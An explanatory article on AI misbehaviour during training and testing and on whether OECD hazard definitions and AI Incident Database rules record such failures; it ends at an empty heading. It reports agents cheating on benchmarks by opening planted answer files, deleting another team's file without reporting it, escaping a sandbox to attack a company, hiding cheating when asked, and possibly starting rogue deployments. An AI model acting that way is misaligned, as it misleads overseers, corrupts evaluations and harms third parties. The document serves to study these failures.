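# AI failures in training and testing, and the incident definitions that leave them out

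## Failures that occur while AI systems are trained and tested

Several organisations keep public records of events in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Much misbehaviour by AI systems falls outside that definition because it happens while a developer is still training or testing the system and hurts nobody outside the company. Some people think the OECD's separate category of "hazard" already covers failures in training and testing, some would limit records to events that did harm or came close to it, and others want laws requiring developers to report failures even when they hurt no one.

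### From training to release

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in stages. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. The model first practises predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks now require the model to work as an agent, running commands, editing files and using other software over many steps instead of giving a single answer.

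In an evaluation, the developer or an outside organisation working with it tests the model by giving it tasks and recording its behaviour, often inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results in June 2026.

Companies also use models internally, sometimes well before any customer sees them. An internal agent may have access to the company's code and computers, so its mistakes can do real damage. For their *Progress Report* (2026), METR's researchers examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They judged it plausible that agents in internal use had a motive to start a small "rogue deployment" and could have done so. In a rogue deployment, agents keep working on their own without any person knowing.

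After release, customers can use the model, and its parameters usually stay fixed. The model can use what a customer types during a conversation, but a bad answer to one customer does not change how it responds to the next. The developer may use customer data to train a later version, which goes through the same stages. The stages also overlap, since researchers keep testing models that are already on sale.

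### Unsafe exploration, side effects and reward hacking

Much of the vocabulary for failures at these stages comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had a certain task in mind but the system "designed and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results". That description includes both harm and deployment, although some of the problems the paper discusses arise while a system is still learning. It illustrates these problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

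Unsafe exploration is damage caused or risked by a learning system as it tries actions to find out what they lead to. A cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with ways of mopping, but it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Even if the designer's reward punishes this heavily, the punishment arrives only after the mop is in the outlet, so the robot learns too late unless someone has built in the knowledge beforehand.

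A side effect is an unwanted change that a system makes to its surroundings while pursuing its assigned goal. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real office contains more breakable things than anyone can list. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general, for instance by measuring how far the room is from its initial state. They pointed out that a robot with that penalty would also resist changes made by other people. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

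The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments, include a simple test of this problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes an environment in which an agent has to get from one location to another without changing its surroundings in a way it cannot reverse. Evaluators now test for similar behaviour in office software. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan scores such behaviour as reward hacking, though it is a side effect under the definition above.

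Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure a system is trained or tested on without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues imagined that their robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, might switch off its own vision so that it wouldn't find any. In the best-known real case, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most human players understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the others. The game does not directly reward progress around the course. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* describes the agent's boat looping "endlessly in a harbor, repeatedly setting itself on fire" without finishing the race.

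DeepMind (2020) traced the boat's circling in CoastRunners to a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make a hard goal easier to learn. The agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. A shaping reward does not encourage circling if each step earns exactly the change in some measure of progress Φ, so that moving from state *s* to state *s′* earns Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). (This ignores the discount that reinforcement learning usually applies to later rewards.) These changes add up to zero around any loop that returns to its starting point, so going in circles earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the agent gained points for each hit and lost none when the boat returned to its starting point, so every further lap raised the total.

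Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has collected many such cases in a public list. Their causes differ. In the boat race, the score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. In the video game Q\*bert, an agent found a programming bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points. Both agents were playing simulated games, and neither hurt anyone.

### Why these failures cluster before release

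Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so errors are part of the method. In a common design, the agent usually chooses the action it currently rates best but sometimes acts at random, which lets it discover alternatives. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time over 1,000,000 steps takes 100,000 random actions. If 1 in 10,000 of these is destructive, the expected number of destructive actions is 10. The chance of completing the training without any is (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. To bring the expected number below one, the developer would have to keep random actions under 1% of all steps, which would probably slow the agent's learning.

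Each of those ten actions would damage property if a physical robot took it, but in a simulation it would only require a reset. The figures are invented. A real agent could do more damage, because the actions it chooses deliberately can also be harmful, or less, because developers often reduce the share of random actions as training goes on. The harm depends above all on what the agent can reach. Software agents usually train and take tests in sandboxes, where mistakes do about as little harm as in a simulation, but sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face.

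Language models explore differently. The training program has the model attempt the same task many times, with attempts varying because the model picks its words partly by chance, and then strengthens whatever scored well. If one attempt in a thousand finds the answer key and scores full marks, the program strengthens that behaviour too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that share the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then went through reinforcement learning, took illegitimate shortcuts in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, did so in 0.6%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. This does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap, because the two models differ in all of their later training, and each was tested on only 40 separate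 tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks.

This kind of learning normally stops once a company releases a model. The model no longer tries actions to find out which ones are rewarded, so unsafe exploration in the strict sense largely ends. A learned tendency to reward hack remains, because it is stored in the released model's parameters.

Tests also produce failures because evaluators design them to. Evaluators choose tasks at the edge of a model's ability, include temptations to misbehave, and sometimes use versions that lack the usual restrictions. METR, for example, had access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Developers also watch their models more closely at this stage. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use with revealing incidents, and few customers keep comparable records. Some of the clustering of failures in training and testing may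 therefore come from closer observation. The case for clustering rests on how these systems learn and how evaluators test them, not on a count of failures at each stage.

### How often current models reward hack

The hardest part of measuring reward hacking is deciding when it has happened. Researchers often ask people or another language model to judge the record of a run, and both can be wrong. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) needed no judge. They started from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 realistic programming tasks, and placed an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests in the agent's workspace. File watchers, small programs that log every access to a file, recorded whether the agent opened or changed the files in the folder.

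Each of five models attempted all 89 tasks under five sets of instructions, for 2,225 runs in total. The instructions ranged from the ordinary task description to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened or altered the planted files.

| Model (developer) | No warning | Warned that the task may contain a "hacking vulnerability" | Warned that answers may have leaked | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
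|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues regard the vague warning as the most realistic condition, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but cannot describe a loophole that nobody has found. Under that warning, four of the five models still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs, and Gemini did so more often than with no warning. Agents cheated more on harder tasks. In half of the runs with a hack, the first hack came in the first quarter of the run.

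These rates are a lower bound in one respect, because the watchers miss any trick that does not involve the planted files. But the "no warning" column probably overstates the problem, because the note inside the folder, as Roth and colleagues print it, explains what the files are for and does not ban opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which is far from concealed cheating. Results under the explicit ban are less ambiguous, though even there GLM-5.2 ran the solution script and reasoned that running a file is not the same as reading it.

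*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) addresses this ambiguity in the design of its tasks. Each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, for example because it is presented as an interview or a competition. Each also has a clue that leads to forbidden help and a defined act that counts as cheating. Finding the clue does not count. In one task the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the file's metadata point to a second file containing the coordinates. Averaged over ten categories of task, cheating scores ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, and its next command opened the file.

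Phan and colleagues also found that two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found, so better searching does not fully explain the newer models' higher rates. Reminders to work independently often lowered the rates but did not reliably bring them to zero. The rates also depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when the researchers replaced its own harness with a general one.

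Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, hid the shortcut in the data instead of in a file. In one task the agent predicts a value *y* for each row of a table, where

*y* = β·*x* + *b* + noise.

Here *x* is a list of 50 measurements, β is a set of weights that an honest method can learn, and *b* is a fixed offset for the person or device that the row describes, unrelated to the measurements. Because the same people or devices appear in both the training rows and the public test rows, an agent can average each one's known values to recover *b*, then look it up for the test rows. This raises the score on the public test, but the gain disappears on a hidden test with new people or devices. Across three tasks and seven agents, two language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Half of the runs had only an instruction to raise the score, and one could argue that those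 agents did as they were told. The other half included an explicit rule against such shortcuts, but the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the rule.

How often a model reward hacks depends heavily on the test, so no single figure gives its rate. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two older benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by breaking the specification, and on at most 2% in EvilGenie, a set of programming problems. Comparisons of these rates are most meaningful within one test.

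Results within single tests suggest that some developers have recently improved. In CheatBench's nine categories other than flattery, Claude Opus 5 had a cheating rate of 48.8% and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 about 11%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. According to Faisal, the results in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5 at 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The uncertainty is wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

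METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since the models could have learned to evade detection. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that reinforcement learning may inadvertently train models to hide evidence of their behavior from monitors. There is already some evidence of concealment. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. However, Phan and colleagues did not find lower cheating rates in runs where the agent said it suspected a test of its honesty.

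Reward hacking can make test results unreliable even when it hurts nobody. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated on its standard harness. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, so the people judging the model's capabilities learned less than they needed to. Reward hacking can also disrupt training. Phan and colleagues cite a training run that Anthropic rolled back after agents learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

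### Harm, close calls and tendencies

Gray Swan's test with the shared store of files helps distinguish three situations that people often conflate when they discuss AI failures. If the store were real and the other team lost its work, the deletion would have caused harm. If the store were real but a colleague happened to have copied the file that morning, the team would lose nothing, and the deletion would be a close call in which only luck prevented harm. In the actual test, the store was part of a scenario and no real team could lose anything, but the deletion still shows a tendency that could cause harm if someone gave the same agent access to a real store. Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing harm requires finding somebody who suffered a loss, and showing a close call requires tracing how the event would have led to one. Showing a tendency requires repeated trials and some reason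 to think the agent would behave the same way outside the test.

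## The case that the OECD's hazard category already covers them

The OECD defines AI incidents, which cause harm, and AI hazards, which could cause harm. Some people think that a close call or a dangerous tendency found in training or testing is already a hazard, and that record-keepers therefore need neither a new category nor a broader definition of "incident".

Their case depends on the exact wording of the definitions that two OECD officials, Perset and Aranda (2024), proposed in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Experts and government delegates had discussed the definitions for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Perset and Aranda called them drafts, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still used the same wording in December 2026.

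### Four kinds of harm, actual or possible

An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which one of four kinds of harm results, directly or indirectly, from developing or using one or more AI systems or from a malfunction in them. A serious AI incident involves more severe harm of the same kinds.

| Kind of harm | Enough for an AI incident | Needed for a serious AI incident |
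|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or other harm to the health of one or more people | A death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | A violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or breach |
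| Property, communities or the environment | Harm, with no stated minimum | Serious harm |

The definition of an AI hazard has the same opening and four harms as the definition of an AI incident, but it requires only that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or to an AI disaster, which is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and smaller hazards into a serious hazard. Each jurisdiction may decide what "serious" means.

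Their notes define the four harms broadly. Health includes mental health. In some countries, critical infrastructure includes the financial system and elections. Harm to rights covers damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and false information, and harm to property covers financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. The harmed party may be a single person, an organisation or a whole society.

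### Applying the definitions before release

The hazard category can cover a model still in training only if the model counts as an AI system. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A sandbox is a virtual environment, so an agent that runs commands inside one meets this definition even if nobody has released it.

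The definitions of both incident and hazard include a system's "development" as well as its "use". Perset and Aranda point out that developing a system may cause harm "even before the system is broadly deployed", and give the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. The example is a poor parallel for a misbehaving agent, because the harm comes from the developer's choice of data rather than the model's behaviour. But the definition isn't limited to harms of that kind. An evaluation is either part of a model's development or a way of using it, so an event can't be excluded for happening during one. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack would still be an incident if it cost Hugging Face money or damaged its property.

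The definitions also do not require the harmed party to be a third party, meaning someone other than the developer and those it engages to build or test the system. Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to game their rewards, and presumably lost computing time that it had paid for. Financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property. Read literally, the definition therefore makes the episode an AI incident, even though nobody outside the company was harmed.

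On that reading, which sets no minimum loss, every training run that a developer has to repeat because its model malfunctioned would also be an incident, and a record of them would be enormous. Perset and Aranda probably did not have a developer's own wasted computing in mind, but excluding it would require a condition that the definition lacks. Defenders of the hazard category do not need the literal reading anyway. Whatever Anthropic lost, a model that has learned to game a reward for honesty could plausibly mislead a customer later, which makes it at least a candidate for the hazard category.

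Perset and Aranda's notes on hazards support the case more directly. They define near misses as events that could have led to an AI incident, and explicitly count them as hazards. They locate hazards in a system's design, training and operating context as well as in the model itself, and accept that hazards may be present at any stage of the system's lifecycle. They also count "AI-related risks" as hazards, to the extent that these could lead to incidents.

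If the shared file store in Gray Swan's test had been real and a copy of the files had happened to exist, the deletion would have been a near miss and therefore a hazard. The deletion in the actual test could not have led to a loss, so anyone who calls it a hazard has to rely on the word "circumstance" in the definition and on the note about risks. A company whose model tends to delete other people's files is in a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm once someone gives the model access to a real store.

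On this reading, the hazard is the model's tendency, and the test is evidence of it. A record would then need one entry for each tendency in each model, rather than one for each bad run. Roth and colleagues' 2,225 runs with five models would support at most five entries, however often the agents cheated.

Opening an answer file causes none of the four harms, so the defender also has to explain how cheating could lead to one. The definition allows indirect routes. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. An official who relied on the lower figure might approve weaker safeguards than the model needed, and that could lead to harm. This route is believable but long, which raises the question of how indirect a route can be and still count as "plausibly" leading to harm.

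### Near misses in 2023 and 2024

The OECD's experts did not always class near misses as hazards. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier ranking from least to most severe: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. A diagram in an annex compares hazards, near misses and incidents, using a self-driving car as the example. A car on sale with known defects is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at a junction, the event is a near miss if it does no identified harm and an incident if it does harm.

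In that scheme, a near miss was an event in which harm was avoided "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". An agent that tried to attack another company and failed only because its sandbox stopped it would not have qualified. One description of hazards from the experts' workshops referred to "known AI system deployments" that carry a particular risk, which would leave out a model that nobody has deployed. The 2024 definitions contain neither restriction, so they fit failures in training and testing better than the earlier drafts did. Whether a failure that a safeguard stops is a near miss remains disputed, but under the 2024 wording it can be a hazard either way.

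Perset and colleagues report that the experts merged the two categories because they saw no objective way to determine when an event had come close to causing an incident. That is a good reason for a simple scheme, and it spares record-keepers a difficult judgement, but the merged category loses detail. It includes both the defective car in the showroom and the car that has just run through a junction. It also includes both an agent that escaped its sandbox and did no damage only because the server it reached was switched off, and an agent that cheated in a test where nothing was at stake. An investigator would want to look at the escape first, but could not identify it from the category alone.

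Other schemes keep more of this information. The 2023 paper describes a scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that gives a near event the same grade as the harm it nearly caused. An event in which a few people almost died is rated "severe", as is one in which a few people died.

Outside AI, the word "incident" often has a broader meaning. Perset and colleagues found that technical standards usually apply it to unexpected events that may or may not do harm. One systems engineering standard covers any "anomalous or unexpected event" during a system's life cycle. AI researchers also differ on the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and reports no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. A defender of the OECD's categories can accept all of this and treat the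 difference as one of labels, since a near miss filed as a hazard is still on record.

### How likely is "plausibly"?

The most serious problem with the hazard test's wording is its lack of a threshold. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, but their definition of a hazard does not specify how much of either is enough. Two readers could therefore apply it honestly and disagree about the agent that exploited a bug in Q\*bert. One could argue that an agent which exploits bugs in a game may do the same in a bank's software, and the other could reply that blinking platforms in a video game would not lead to harm.

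Measured rates raise the same difficulty. Gray Swan found cheating rates from under 1% to over 60%, depending on the model. If the category covers any model that sometimes cheats, it covers the best and the worst of these models, and probably every capable agent on the market. If it requires a substantial chance of harm, somebody has to decide what chance counts as substantial, and that depends on what customers use the agent for as well as on its cheating rate.

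Some other fields, such as aviation, have stricter wording. The EU regulation on aviation accidents that Perset and colleagues quote in their 2023 survey requires a serious incident to involve circumstances indicating "a high probability of an accident". The survey suggested a similar test for serious AI hazards, which would need "a high probability" of leading to a serious incident. In the 2024 definition this became "could plausibly lead to". The looser wording covers more failures from training and testing but gives less guidance on which to leave out.

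According to the 2023 paper, terms for severity are vague unless they are quantified, but numerical thresholds involve arbitrary choices and may not carry over from one country to another. The experts merged near misses into hazards because they could not judge objectively how close an event came to causing harm. But deciding whether an event "could plausibly" cause harm requires much the same judgement, so the difficulty remains when deciding what counts as a hazard.

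A defender can answer that a low bar suits a record meant for learning, because an unnecessary entry takes a few minutes while a missing one may hide a warning. This argument is convincing for a voluntary library of cases but less so for a legal duty, because a company that faces a fine for failing to report needs to know in advance which events to report. The low bar also limits what the totals can show. If two record-keepers read "plausibly" differently, a rise in the number of hazards may reflect a change of record-keeper.

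### The 2025 reporting framework

An incident that fits a definition is recorded only if somebody reports it. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out what a report should contain. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI monitor and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms run by a non-profit. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that supplied missing details, for a total of 29.

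Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it (for example, as the direct cause or through human error)
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- the severity
- the type of harm

The remaining 22 are optional, including the date, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. A valid report could therefore omit the model's name, although most submitters would presumably give it in the description.

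The severity field offers hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". A failure that hurt nobody can therefore be reported as a hazard or serious hazard, which supports the view that no new category is necessary. "Near miss" is not an option, so a submitter who wants to record that harm was close has to use "other" or explain it in the description. Submitters must also choose a type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic, and there is no option for "no harm". But the 2024 paper's discussion of harm types uses "harm" for both potential and actual harm, so a submitter could reasonably choose the type of harm that might have followed.

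No criterion records the lifecycle stage at which the event happened. The nearest one, breadth of deployment, is optional and starts with a pilot project, so a model in training fits naturally only under "other". A submitter can link the event to the system's training data or to the model, but a chatbot that has been on sale for a year can also fail because of its training data. The submitter can select "research and development" as the business function in which the event occurred, but that would apply equally to a drug company whose researchers got a bad answer from a chatbot.

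Suppose a developer reported that an agent in testing had deleted a real file, with no lasting loss because a colleague had a copy. The form would show a hazard with possible harm to property, but it has no field for whether the hazard arose before release. Anyone who wanted to count such hazards, or check whether they predicted failures after release, would have to read the free-text descriptions one by one. An extra field would fix this without changing the definition of a hazard. Perset and colleagues allow for such changes, since they expect other reporting systems to adjust the framework, for example by making more of the criteria mandatory.

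Anyone may submit a report under the framework. Submitters can describe their relation to the event in several ways, including as an employee of the developer, a user of the system, a person affected by it, a representative of a regulator or a member of a public-interest group. The framework itself does not require reports, because it is a common format that governments can adopt for voluntary or mandatory reporting and does not replace national rules.

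A contained failure, one whose effects stay inside the training or test environment, has no victims and is not visible to customers, so only the developer's staff and any outside evaluators are in a position to report it. The form requires information about the submitter and lists role, email address and affiliation among the details. An employee would therefore have reason to hesitate before reporting a failure that the company preferred to keep quiet. Participants in the workshops behind the 2023 paper recommended ways for whistleblowers to come forward. They also expected people harmed by AI to submit most reports, which fits incidents much better than hazards found in a test.

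The public cannot yet submit reports to the OECD's monitor. In December 2026, the OECD said that an open submission process following the framework was "currently being developed", the same sentence it had used in September 2025. Until the process opens, the monitor takes its events from news outlets and uses language models to sort them. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says the project started with press reports because many other incidents are not disclosed publicly. The OECD's analysis of the data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), also relies on media coverage.

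A contained failure enters this record only if someone who knows about it publishes it and a news outlet then covers it. Developers and evaluators do publish some, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the category is not empty. But a careful company that tests a great deal and publishes the results could appear in the record more often than a careless one that publishes nothing.

### Who would have to report

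Defenders of the hazard category can reply that this objection concerns duties, which the OECD never meant its definitions to impose. It intended them to give jurisdictions "flexibility" to decide which incidents and hazards to address. Without any new concept, a government could adopt the definition of a hazard as it stands, require developers to report hazards found in training and testing, set a threshold for "plausibly" and add a field for the lifecycle stage. On this view, any gaps in the record are the fault of governments that have not used the category.

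The reply is a sound defence of the definition, but it includes the concession that the category does not by itself put any event on record. Someone who wants to know about failures inside AI companies therefore gets terms for describing them but no information about them. Participants in the OECD's 2022 workshops gave reasons for leaving reporting voluntary. They argued that a mandatory system could discourage companies from reporting on themselves and might therefore capture near misses less well. They also wanted to keep the legal burden on businesses low, and they thought a voluntary system would need strong trust because companies would be risking their reputations. They offered no evidence on how many near misses companies would report voluntarily.

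Because jurisdictions can set the scope, they can also leave out potential harm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to death, serious damage or major disruption. Perset and colleagues cited this definition in 2023 as covering both potential and actual harm. The version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which Perset and Aranda reprint in an annex, covers only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" the listed harms. The EU's regulation on medical devices has kept the wider wording. If an AI system nearly caused a death during testing, the event would be a serious hazard under the OECD's definitions but not a "serious incident" under the AI Act's.

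## The case for recording only events with harm or near harm

Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, set a higher bar than the OECD does. They file an event as an incident only if an AI system allegedly harmed someone or something, or came close to it, so a failure that stays inside a test normally does not qualify. The argument for this approach is that a public record should focus on the people whom AI systems have hurt or nearly hurt, and that a small team can keep such a record accurate.

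The harm threshold is older than the current rules. According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, the people who gathered the first cases through Google searches left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm.

### The inclusion test

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in the second version of their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, dated 1 October 2026, give editors five questions to ask:

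1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even without knowing the exact model?
3. Did the AI system help cause the harmful event?
4. Did the event do harm, or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Editors record public allegations without deciding whether they are true, so a lawsuit can be enough for an entry. The harm can be modest. A court filing that someone had to correct or an unjustified account suspension may qualify, but a chatbot that goes offline for an afternoon normally does not.

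For the third question, editors apply a "but-for" test. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and if it would, the event is not an AI incident. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI program exposed employee data because of conventional access controls. AI was the purpose of the program but did not cause the leak. An event can count even if the system was not the only cause and did not malfunction. For example, a fraud committed with voice-cloning software counts even though the software may have worked as its maker intended.

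Most failures in training and testing easily pass the but-for test, because they consist of the model's own behaviour. However, they usually involve no harm or near harm.

A near harm occurs when an AI system helps create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something independent of the system prevents the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, editors record a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard contained the event. A bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer also counts as an outside intervention.

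The rule is harder to apply to an agent in a sandbox. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and an organisation's procedures, so the sandbox and the staff who monitor it could be part of the system. If they are, an escape that they stopped would not be a near harm. But by the same reasoning, the worker who cuts the robot's power might be an operator too. The rule is clearer when the agent reaches somebody else's computers. An attempted attack can be a near harm if a real target was in credible danger and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance saved it. An agent that escaped and did no damage only because the server it reached was switched off would probably qualify, although Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat every blocked probe this way.

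They also list material that editors should presume to be outside the incident collection. The list includes benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that "remain inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use". It includes proof-of-concept security demonstrations, unless somebody used the weakness to do harm or an outside party came credibly close to harm. It also includes forecasts, general criticism of a product and routine downtime.

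The first of these exclusions covers Roth and colleagues' planted answer files and the deletion in Gray Swan's simulated file store. The phrase "no consequential use" could still allow some test failures to count as incidents. An invented legal citation in a private draft is normally an error, but it becomes an incident once a lawyer files it with a court. By the same logic, a test score that a model obtained by cheating might qualify if a customer relied on it and lost money.

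A source in an excluded category still qualifies if it documents a concrete event that passes the tests for cause and harm. Atherton and McGregor treat all their rules as defaults, which editors can set aside where following them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. They want departures to be narrow, with a short note when one affects matters such as a record's boundaries.

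The exclusion therefore depends on an event's effects, not the stage at which it happened. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database's home page listed as an incident a safety test in which agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The database also hosts labels from CSET, one of which records whether an event was a test or demonstration by developers or researchers in controlled conditions, according to the annotation instructions on the database's site. Only 214 of the more than 750 incidents on file in 2024 had CSET's labels. The OECD's reporting framework has no field for whether an event was a test.

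### The issue category

At first the database had no category for reports that fell short of an incident. By late 2022 it held more than 300 incidents, and a backlog of reports that did not qualify had built up in the review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier for them, the "issue", defined as an alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected". The current definition of an issue also covers near harms that have yet to occur.

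McGregor and colleagues based their category for reports that are not incidents on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known weaknesses in software. Someone who runs a web server can fix a weakness before a thief exploits it, and McGregor and colleagues thought people should be able to act on AI risks in the same way. Their post introducing the category gave examples. One report described an AI "prosecutor" in China that was said to press charges with 97% accuracy, but no wrongful charge had come to light. Another described researchers who fooled a machine-learning system by altering street signs, but nobody had yet caused a crash this way.

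The hardest case in the 2022 paper concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using it on Palestinians, but none described a known misidentification. The editors could have treated the system's existence as a violation of the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. That would have raised a problem with the but-for test, because removing the system might not remove the harm that the checkpoint's human operators caused. They filed the reports as issues, keeping them in the database without deciding whether the system itself caused harm.

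McGregor and colleagues also hoped that the second tier would encourage disclosure. If a country punished companies for failing to report incidents, it could waive the penalty for a company that reported an event before it was classified. They described a similar distinction in American aviation, where reporting an accident is always compulsory but reporting a less serious incident is voluntary unless an authority demands it.

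The issue category is still small. eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026), a blog post from June, found 403 issue reports among 6,330 search results, or about 6%. These figures count source documents, and several often describe one incident, so the share of issues among database entries may differ. The category covers hazards, vulnerabilities and recurring concerns, including papers on theoretical attacks and studies that find a pattern of harm without identifying particular events. A test failure could fit there, but Atherton and McGregor also let editors leave material out of the database entirely if they find no qualifying event.

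An issue also contains less information than an incident. An incident has its own number, a description by the editors, and fields for the developer, deployer, harmed party and system. An issue is a source document labeled as an issue. The database's company pages collect incidents, so a reader who looked up a developer there would probably not find a test failure that the editors had filed as an issue.

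Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, said they would align their "issue" category with the OECD's "hazard". The October 2026 guide still uses "issue", and the two categories do not match exactly because the OECD counts a near miss as a hazard, while the AIID counts a near harm as an incident, as in its early entry on Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

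### Why stop at near harm?

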